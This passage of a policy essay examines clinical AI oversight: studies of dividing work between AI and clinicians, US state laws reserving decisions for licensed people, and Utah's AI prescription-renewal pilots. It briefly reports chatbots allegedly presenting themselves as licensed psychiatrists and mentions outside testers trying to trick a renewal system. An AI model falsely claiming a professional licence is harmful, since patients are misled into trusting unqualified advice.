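Alerts did not work by themselves, however. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see them. After Penda coached its clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues', the share among those with the tool fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors rose from about 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, down from 45% of visits to 35%. They seem to have learned from the tool, the opposite of what Budzyń and colleagues feared in Poland, though the study lasted only 11 weeks and did not test them after removing the tool.

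Dividing the work between AI and clinicians avoids the problem of combining two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to calculate the best way to assign X-ray cases. They found that most should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. The AI did better when it was confident that a problem was absent, and radiologists did better when the AI was unsure. No hospital had tried this policy. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

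All three designs use human effort only where it is most likely to improve a decision. If a clinician has to approve every case instead, most of the clinician's attention goes to answers that were already right.

### What accuracy leaves out

These results weaken the argument that clinicians should have the final say because it makes decisions more accurate. Most of the experiments did not test the other arguments for giving clinicians the final say.

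Accountability is one reason to give a clinician the final say. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, describe human supervision as the layer of a clinical AI system that provides "final accountability". An injured patient needs someone who can explain the decision, compensate for the harm and, if necessary, lose a licence. But this does not require a clinician to approve every case. The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for the system's errors by contract, and a medical director could answer for a whole service. Either arrangement is better than requiring a signature from someone who cannot realistically catch the errors, because that person would be blamed for decisions they do not control.

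The second argument is that clinicians have information the AI lacks. The radiologists in Agarwal's study became more accurate when they saw the patient's history, which the AI never received. Part of this advantage will disappear as developers connect AI to medical records, but part will last longer because some facts never reach the record, such as a swollen lip that a nurse notices or a patient's admission that she stopped taking her tablets months ago. This is a strong reason to have a person see the patient, but a weaker reason to let that person overrule the AI afterwards, since the person could give the AI the missing fact and run it again.

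Values are different, because some questions have no right answer for *a* to measure. Suppose lisinopril controls a woman's blood pressure but gives her a dry cough, and she sings in a choir. Whether to put up with the cough, switch drugs or accept a somewhat higher blood pressure depends on what she cares about. The experiments scored answers against those of a panel or a rubric, so a clinician could not get credit for finding out that she sings. AI could ask her too, and might do it well, but the choice would still be hers.

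## 2024 to 2026: laws that reserve decisions for licensed people

While researchers tested whether a clinician's final say improves decisions, American states passed laws that require a licensed person to make certain decisions, however accurate the AI is. Some reserve a whole field of care, such as psychotherapy, for licensed people. Others reserve clinical judgement in general, refusals to pay for treatment, or only the use of professional titles.

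State legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Manatt Health reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). By the end of July, 33 had become law across 22 states. The count covers every kind of health AI bill, so only some of these laws reserve decisions for licensed people.

### Therapy in Illinois and Nevada

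Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, divides therapists' uses of AI into three groups.

Therapists may freely use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and messages about appointments. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping therapy notes and finding referrals. If AI does this work from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first learn what the AI is for and agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement.

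Illinois forbids the third group. A therapist may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions", hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it, so the plan can be a human-approved AI decision but not an autonomous one.

The ban on using AI to detect emotions has no exception for a therapist's approval. National Law Review's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Regulate the Use of AI* (2025) describes AI agents that detect mental health concerns and can contact emergency services when someone is in crisis. An Illinois therapist apparently may not use AI to detect such concerns, even to be warned that a client may be suicidal.

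The Act also bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Self-help materials are exempt if they do not purport to offer therapy, so a general chatbot that comforts a distressed user probably falls outside the ban. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on therapists do not bind psychiatrists. Read literally, the definition would also stop psychiatrists from conducting therapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

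The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is stricter with professionals and covers psychiatrists. Professionals may not use AI "in connection with" providing mental health care directly to a patient, so a treatment plan drafted by AI seems unlawful even if a psychiatrist approves it. AI may still help with scheduling, billing and session notes, but the professional must "independently review the accuracy" of anything it writes in the notes. A professional who breaks these rules commits unprofessional conduct and may face discipline from a licensing board.

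Nevada bars companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it. They also may not suggest that the AI is a therapist or can provide such care. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. The word "specifically" again seems to exempt general chatbots, though people may well use them for the same purpose.

### Clinical judgement in Texas and California

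The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to help diagnose patients and recommend treatment if they stay within the scope of their licence and no other law forbids it. They must also review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

The review condition is weaker than it sounds. An earlier version of the Texas bill would have required practitioners to review the records to ensure that the data were accurate. A House amendment replaced that duty with the reference to records standards, which deal largely with whether a record is complete, timely and legible. A practitioner could arguably meet those standards with a complete, timely and legible record of a wrong diagnosis, though the ordinary standard of care would still apply. The state can fine a practitioner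 up to $5,000 for each negligent violation, but an agency may suspend a licence under this law only after three or more violations.

California's newest law, AB 1979, goes further. It forbids clinics and hospitals to let AI "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for someone with a licence (final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). It also forbids them to have AI direct unlicensed staff in such a function, so a clinic cannot avoid the rule by having a receptionist carry out the AI's instructions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. A California clinic that let AI send lisinopril renewals straight to the pharmacy would almost certainly break this law, even if physicians checked every renewal the next day.

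The law does not list the reserved functions, so its effect on existing autonomous AI is uncertain. A clinic using LumineticsCore, the retinal screening system, could argue that the physician who orders the test and reviews the result makes the diagnosis. An opponent could reply that the physician never looks at the image.

AB 1979 also covers AI that only advises. Clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The April 2026 version of the bill was stricter. It prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the AI's output and required professionals to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision (California Assembly, *AB 1979*, 2026). The final law protects clinicians' ability to disagree with the AI but does not require them to exercise independent judgement in each case.

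*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described the new law as empowering doctors to "make the final call". On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two related bills, including AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding AI. According to the physician Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Newsom objected that the bill would have the state's Labor Commissioner judge clinical standards, a task outside that office's expertise. The veto message did not address another provision, which would have limited a defendant's ability to blame a clinician for failing to override the AI.

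The other was SB 903, on AI in mental health care. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that it passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1. The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Newsom thought its restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results.

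### Refusals to pay

Many of the laws that reserve decisions for licensed people concern payment rather than treatment. American insurers often check whether a patient medically needs a drug, scan or operation before paying for it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) prohibits AI from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care as not medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. The law does not limit what AI may do when a clinic diagnoses or treats someone.

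The distinction between refusing coverage and refusing treatment can make little difference to a patient who cannot afford the treatment without insurance. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) notes that courts have treated refusals of coverage as medical decisions, and that some regulators therefore think an AI making them could be practising medicine without a licence.

Many states had such a rule before AI became a concern. Holland & Knight lists laws from the 1990s onward that require a clinician to make or review refusals, including one in Missouri from 1997. The newer laws differ mainly in how much they let AI contribute. A separate 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making a refusal, even in part. From January 2027, Georgia will let AI take part but require a clinician to review the claim before any refusal. Washington forbids insurers to rely solely on AI and requires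 them to report the percentage of their refusals in which AI assisted.

Several states let AI approve requests without a clinician. This makes sense for insurance, where a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but a mistaken refusal can harm the patient. It is a poor model for prescribing, because an AI might wrongly renew lisinopril for someone whose kidneys are failing. For prescribing, it might be safer to let AI withhold a renewal and send the patient to a physician, but not grant one.

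### Titles and false claims to a licence

The narrowest laws restrict only the words an AI may use to describe itself. Oregon bars chatbots from using the title "nurse" or similar titles, and Cooley described it in 2025 as the only state with such a law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers the health professions generally. It bars companies from letting their AI use terms, letters or phrases that imply it is a licensed provider, as Helms explains in *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The licensing board for the relevant profession can act against violations. The Medical Board of California planned a special enforcement code for the law, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

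These laws stop a particular kind of deception but don't limit what the AI does. A chatbot presented as an AI health assistant can still give the same advice as one presented as a doctor. Rules that require companies to disclose their use of AI have a similar limit.

Enforcement against chatbots has mostly targeted claims of this kind. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI, a company whose users create chatbot characters, over chatbots that allegedly presented themselves as mental health professionals. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker under the state's medical licensing law, alleging that one character had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. A false claim to a licence is relatively easy to prove, but it would be harder to show that a chatbot practised medicine if it told users it was not a doctor and then advised them to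 change their medication dose.

### What medical boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians. In 2024 it adopted a policy that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the patient's care and accountable for harm. A physician who follows the AI's advice should be able to give a reason for doing so. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

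This comes closer to requiring physicians to think than anything in the Texas or California statutes on clinical care, but it is guidance, and each state board decides how to apply it. Under the policy, physicians who depart from the AI's advice should also document why. That is reasonable for the patient's record, but in a busy clinic it makes agreeing with the AI quicker than disagreeing.

Counselling boards take much the same position. A document from their national association makes counsellors responsible for the care they provide "regardless of the tools they use" and tells them to let clients opt out of AI. Helms attached the document to her memo for a California licensing board.

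### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Congress removed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from a federal budget bill before passing the bill, as Cooley reports. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the laws described here remain in force unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

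Tanner reported in November 2026 that medical AI still had no comprehensive federal framework. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told her that technology companies facing 50 sets of rules might decide smaller states were "not worth it". A federal statute could fix that problem, but its effect on therapy bans and licensing rules would depend on its wording. Congress might override state rules on how companies build AI while leaving states to decide who may practise medicine.

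### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act gives human oversight duties to both the developers of high-risk AI and the organizations that use it. Under Article 14, developers must design the AI so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must help them stay alert to automation bias. Hospitals must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

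Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. When AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but the article has no equivalent rule for medicine. ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, could therefore probably comply if hospital staff can monitor it and switch it off. The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the date to August 2028.

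Britain reserves fewer medical acts for licensed people than American states do. The Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor, but no general law bans unregistered people from diagnosing illness. Medicines law, however, requires prescriptions to come from a doctor or another authorized professional. An NHS service can therefore let DERM discharge patients with harmless moles, but AI could not issue a prescription by itself. The General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI.

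China has the most direct ban. Its 2022 rules for online medical care forbid AI to impersonate or replace a physician. They require the physician who sees the patient to issue any prescription personally, and they prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Because the rules cover online care, they largely don't address AI that reads scans inside a hospital.

### Two hundred approvals an hour

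Suppose a clinician approves 200 AI decisions an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The table applies each rule to the kind of decision it covers.

| Rule | What the person must do | Is 18 seconds enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Review and approve AI's treatment plans | Perhaps, because the law does not define "review" |
| Nevada therapy law | Keep AI out of direct care and check the accuracy of AI's notes | No for care, and probably not for checking notes |
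| Texas SB 1188 | Review AI's records to medical records standards | Possibly, if the records are in order |
| California SB 1120, refusals to pay | Consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Very unlikely |
| California AB 1979 | Nothing specific, but the clinic must protect the clinician's ability to use judgement | Doubtful if the clinic sets the pace |
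| Federation of State Medical Boards policy | Have a reason for following the AI | Only in simple cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Oversee the AI with enough training and authority to override it | Unclear, because the Act sets no time per case |
| China's online care rules | Issue the prescription personally | Probably not, if AI wrote it |

SB 1120 comes closest to requiring real review because it lists what the clinician must consider. Arizona's law on refusals is also demanding. Holland & Knight reports that it requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Illinois and Texas rules on care are much easier to satisfy with a signature.

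ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims and that the company's doctors then refused more than 300,000 of them over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Many states already required a physician to make such refusals, so the requirement alone had not guaranteed that anyone read the file.

A quick review can still be careful, though. Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study typically spent even less time on mammograms that AI had labelled normal, yet they found cancers among them. But a specialist can take in a mammogram's images quickly, whereas a proper prescription renewal can take longer.

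None of the rules in the table sets a maximum caseload, but US federal rules set one for laboratory workers who screen cervical smears by eye. These workers may examine at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, or about 12 an hour. Congress ordered limits after reports that overworked screeners were missing cancers. A similar limit on approvals of AI output would be easy to check from a computer's log, though the right number would differ between renewing a blood pressure prescription and approving a treatment plan for psychosis.

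### Accountability, access and jobs

The best argument for reserving decisions is accountability. Under SB 1120, a refusal sent to a physician must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional who made it. That professional could also lose their licence, which may matter more to them than a $10,000 fine does to a large company. National Nurses United, a union, says that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients.

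Accountability works only if clinicians can disagree with the AI without being penalized at work. California's AB 2575 would have helped protect those who do. Without it, a nurse who rejects the AI's advice must rely on older employment protections.

The main drawback of reserving decisions for licensed people is reduced access to care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) acknowledges that AI could expand care in remote and underserved areas. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment.

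There is some evidence that AI therapy can work. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues reported a randomized trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist, but a waiting list is a fair comparison for people who cannot find or afford one. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial does not show that the chatbot is safe without supervision.

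The therapy bans apply regardless of such evidence. A company that proved its chatbot safe and effective would still need the law changed before it could offer therapy in Illinois. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for clinical research, which would make it easier to find out whether the ban is justified.

Critics also suspect that these laws protect professionals from competition, and professional groups have been involved in the legislation. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV) claims a leading role in passing the Nevada ban, and the California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. An official description of the Illinois law, quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), lists "protecting the jobs" of behavioural health providers among its aims.

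Professionals may also know the dangers best, so their support does not show that a law is bad. The suspicion that they want to limit competition is most convincing for the therapy bans, which remove a possible competitor whether or not it works. It is much less convincing for the laws on insurance refusals, which make it harder for insurers to deny patients coverage.

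## 2025 and 2026: AI decisions that physicians check afterwards

While Illinois and Nevada were banning AI therapists, Utah was signing agreements that let AI prescribe drugs. Physicians would approve every prescription at first. If that went well, they would later check prescriptions only after the AI had sent them to a pharmacy. The first of these pilots, which is also the best-known example of AI prescribing, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it was still in its first phase, and physicians were reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

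### g-AMIE: approval before any advice

AMIE is a conversational AI that Google researchers built to take medical histories and suggest diagnoses. A 2025 version, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), interviews patients by text but is not allowed to tell them what is probably wrong or what to do about it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) modelled this arrangement on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

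The system first asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It then lists tentative diagnoses and asks questions to help it choose between them. Finally, it summarizes the conversation so the patient can correct it. A second program removes any individual advice from each reply before the patient sees it. A third writes a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it if necessary, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

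The physician reviews g-AMIE's advice after the conversation but before the advice takes effect. All of it is therefore a human-approved AI decision, unlike a prescription that physicians check after the patient has received it.

In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They were interviewed by g-AMIE, by a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by a group of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. All three were barred from giving advice, and more experienced physicians then reviewed their notes and messages. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE higher than both human groups on most measures, including the quality of the history, the diagnosis and the plan. The final decisions after physician review were also better when g-AMIE had done the interview.

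Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, because physicians do not normally interview a patient without giving any advice and then write up the case for someone else to decide. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to working this way. Physicians reviewed g-AMIE's cases in less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier research, but the study did not time ordinary consultations for comparison. The review also depends on the information the AI gives the physician, and one of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

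In 2026 researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported that the AI system AMIE had taken histories from 100 real patients, rather than actors, before their urgent care appointments. People watched every conversation live and did not have to stop any for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. All the patients then saw a clinician, so the study did not test AI care without one.

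Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first pilot, studied 500 urgent care visits held by video or text. Its AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. It covered new complaints, so it offers little evidence on whether someone who has taken lisinopril for six years should keep taking it.

### How Utah suspends a rule

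Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes or suspends named rules for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the first period can last up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each. The office can end an agreement at any time.

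Doctronic signed in October 2025, and Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, makes three main concessions:

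- The state's licensing division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice.
- The AI satisfies several of the duties of a telehealth provider, such as documenting the patient's history, if it follows the agreed steps. It does not have to keep a medical record for the patient.
- The division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as that clinician has no direct contact with the patient.

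Federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue stay in force. The legal basis for the first concession, a promise not to enforce the licensing law, is somewhat weak. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined regulatory mitigation as terms on restitution, time to correct a violation, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. The promise seems to depend on that last phrase.

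The third concession matters most for accountability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription is issued under a physician's name and licence, and that professional licensing standards are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, a physician whose only role is to have the AI's renewals issued under their name faces no professional discipline for it. A patient could still sue, but the threat of losing a licence would mostly disappear in the later phases of the pilot, and that threat is a major reason for reserving decisions for licensed people.

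### Which drugs the AI may renew

Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, including lisinopril, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

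The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a May 2026 memorandum that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is wrong by ordinary clinical standards, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians adjust by blood test, and metformin and lisinopril, for which they normally test kidney function. In the same memorandum, the office included kidney and thyroid tests among the useful information that a pharmacy record lacks.

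The memorandum proposed extra safeguards for some drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and pass any worrying answer to a physician. The patient would need current blood tests on file and would see a physician at about 90 days and every six months after that. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can upset the body's salt balance, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office proposed no such test for lisinopril, although that drug can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

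### The steps of a renewal

Suppose the 58-year-old woman from the first section asks Doctronic to renew her lisinopril.

1. The website tells her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where to complain. She has to acknowledge this before going on.
2. An outside company verifies her identity, and she uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The AI reads the drug, dose and name.
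3. The AI checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If the case is complicated, or her answers conflict or suggest harm from the drug, it goes to a physician.
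6. Otherwise the AI recommends the renewal. In the first phase a physician must approve it, while in later phases it would go straight to the pharmacy, marked as coming from AI.

She or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician.

The fourth step is the weakest because Surescripts does not hold her blood test results. If her potassium was high last month and nobody told her, or she has forgotten, the AI will not detect it. The office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

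It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or give the patient a free video appointment. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and many of them would have no record to retrieve. Instead it recommended that Doctronic offer both options and write down why patients decline. This compromise keeps the service open to people who may need it most, but the AI has less information about them than about other patients.

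### From approval to sampling

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy gets it. For the next 1,000, the AI sends its renewals at once and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. (Some press reports describe the second phase as a 10% sample, which does not match the agreement.)

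The state has since tightened the first step. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot now advances one group of drugs at a time, and each move requires 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would not show whether the AI can handle blood thinners.

The original agreement says Doctronic will measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate that the AI must reach.

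### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

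Another figure in circulation, 97%, is the share of cases in which at least one physician thought the renewal appropriate. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician looked at the case when the first asked for more information.

For every 1,000 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
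| First physician wanted more information, but the second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought this was right | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought this was overcautious | 87 |

Both percentages are correct, but 91% is the better measure of how often a physician would have approved the AI's renewal. The 97% also includes renewals that the first physician questioned but a second approved. No second physician reviewed the 655 cases that the first had approved, and one would probably have questioned some of them.

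Physicians also disagree with each other, so 91% might be as high as the agreement between two physicians reviewing each other's renewals. The published figures do not show whether it is. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to report how often the AI disagrees with physicians, compared with a measured rate of disagreement among people, which is the right comparison.

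A more serious weakness is that the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic. They also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a swollen lip, they would not have known about it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it. The state has begun an independent review.

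Safety reports were reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as posing anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards would protect typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

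The office responded to the 87 overcautious referrals by saying that caution was welcome in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, but the tuned AI would differ from the one the physicians reviewed.

### The medical board against the state

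On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The board's first complaint was that it had learned of the pilot only after it had started. The state answered that several practising medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. It promised to involve the board more in future, but objected in a footnote that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The board was right that it should have had a say in advance, since it advises the state on licensing physicians. The Associated Press reported in July that the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot included no doctors.

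The clinical objection was that every refill requires someone to reassess the patient, and that without this, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state replied that the AI does reassess patients, checking for side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the drug still works, and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody reassesses the patient, but it does not show that the AI does so well enough, which the pilot is meant to test.

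The board also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" must not override patient safety. The state said it had no financial interest in any company. But Doctronic does have a financial interest, and its own physicians were producing the evidence the state would use to decide whether to let the AI act alone.

Finally, the state saw no reason to suspend a pilot in which a physician reviewed every refill. This was a good defence of the first phase, but the board mainly feared renewals without a physician's authorization. The state responded to that fear only with an assurance that the AI would first have to be shown to work.

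The board gained influence but not a veto. It now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. Companies making new proposals will also face technical and clinical checks by outside evaluators.

### Other critics

The consumer group Public Citizen called the pilot a dangerous first step towards autonomous medical practice and urged federal regulators, including the FDA, not to ignore it. The FDA had not decided whether such AI is a medical device, and Utah says its agreements do not change the agency's powers. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He wants AI to meet common standards before it practises medicine.

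According to TechTarget, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system that has already been accepted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original system did.

The state's own memorandum supported the first criticism. In May 2026, four months after launch, the office reported that Doctronic had written in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the same section, the company denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing these provisions for renewals. By October it was telling the public that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability and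 must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. These requirements protect patients, but the state should have imposed them before the first renewal.

Scope creep is harder to judge. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that the system is safe. The company needs the state's approval for each addition, so the greater risk is probably that evidence from the early, easy drugs will make officials too relaxed about the later ones.

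### Psychiatric renewals and first prescriptions for acne

Utah's agreement with the company Legion Health covers fewer drugs for patients at higher risk. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI may renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or any controlled drug. It must stop and pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. The state justifies the agreement by saying that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care.

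TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days if a working day is eight hours. That wait may be acceptable for a troublesome side effect, but someone who has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts needs help much sooner, for example from a crisis line.

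In October 2026 Utah went beyond prescription renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, more refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. In the acne pilot, an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses mild to moderate acne and chooses a cream or gel such as tretinoin or clindamycin. It may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The system blocks or refers patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

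In Utah's acne pilot, two Utah physicians must at first independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, which is one more physician than an ordinary visit requires. Sunil's (2026) headline, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, gave the impression that no doctor was involved, and Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, had described Doctronic's renewals in the same way. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, more accurately wrote that the new pilots could "ultimately" run without human review.

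The three agreements set different hurdles:

| Pilot | Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Agreement needed to move on | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of about 190 drugs | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No figure in the original agreement | All of the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | One physician, for the first 250 requests | Above 98% | All of the next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99%, then monthly random samples |
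| Nolla Health, first prescriptions for acne | Two physicians, for every prescription in the first stage | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed exclusion | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both numerical tests in the table, and even 97% would fail Legion's. The state's agreements with the companies may measure physicians' agreement with the AI differently, and a request for a laboratory result is a milder disagreement than a refusal. Still, the state would have trouble explaining why an AI that renews blood thinners should advance with less agreement than one that prescribes acne cream.

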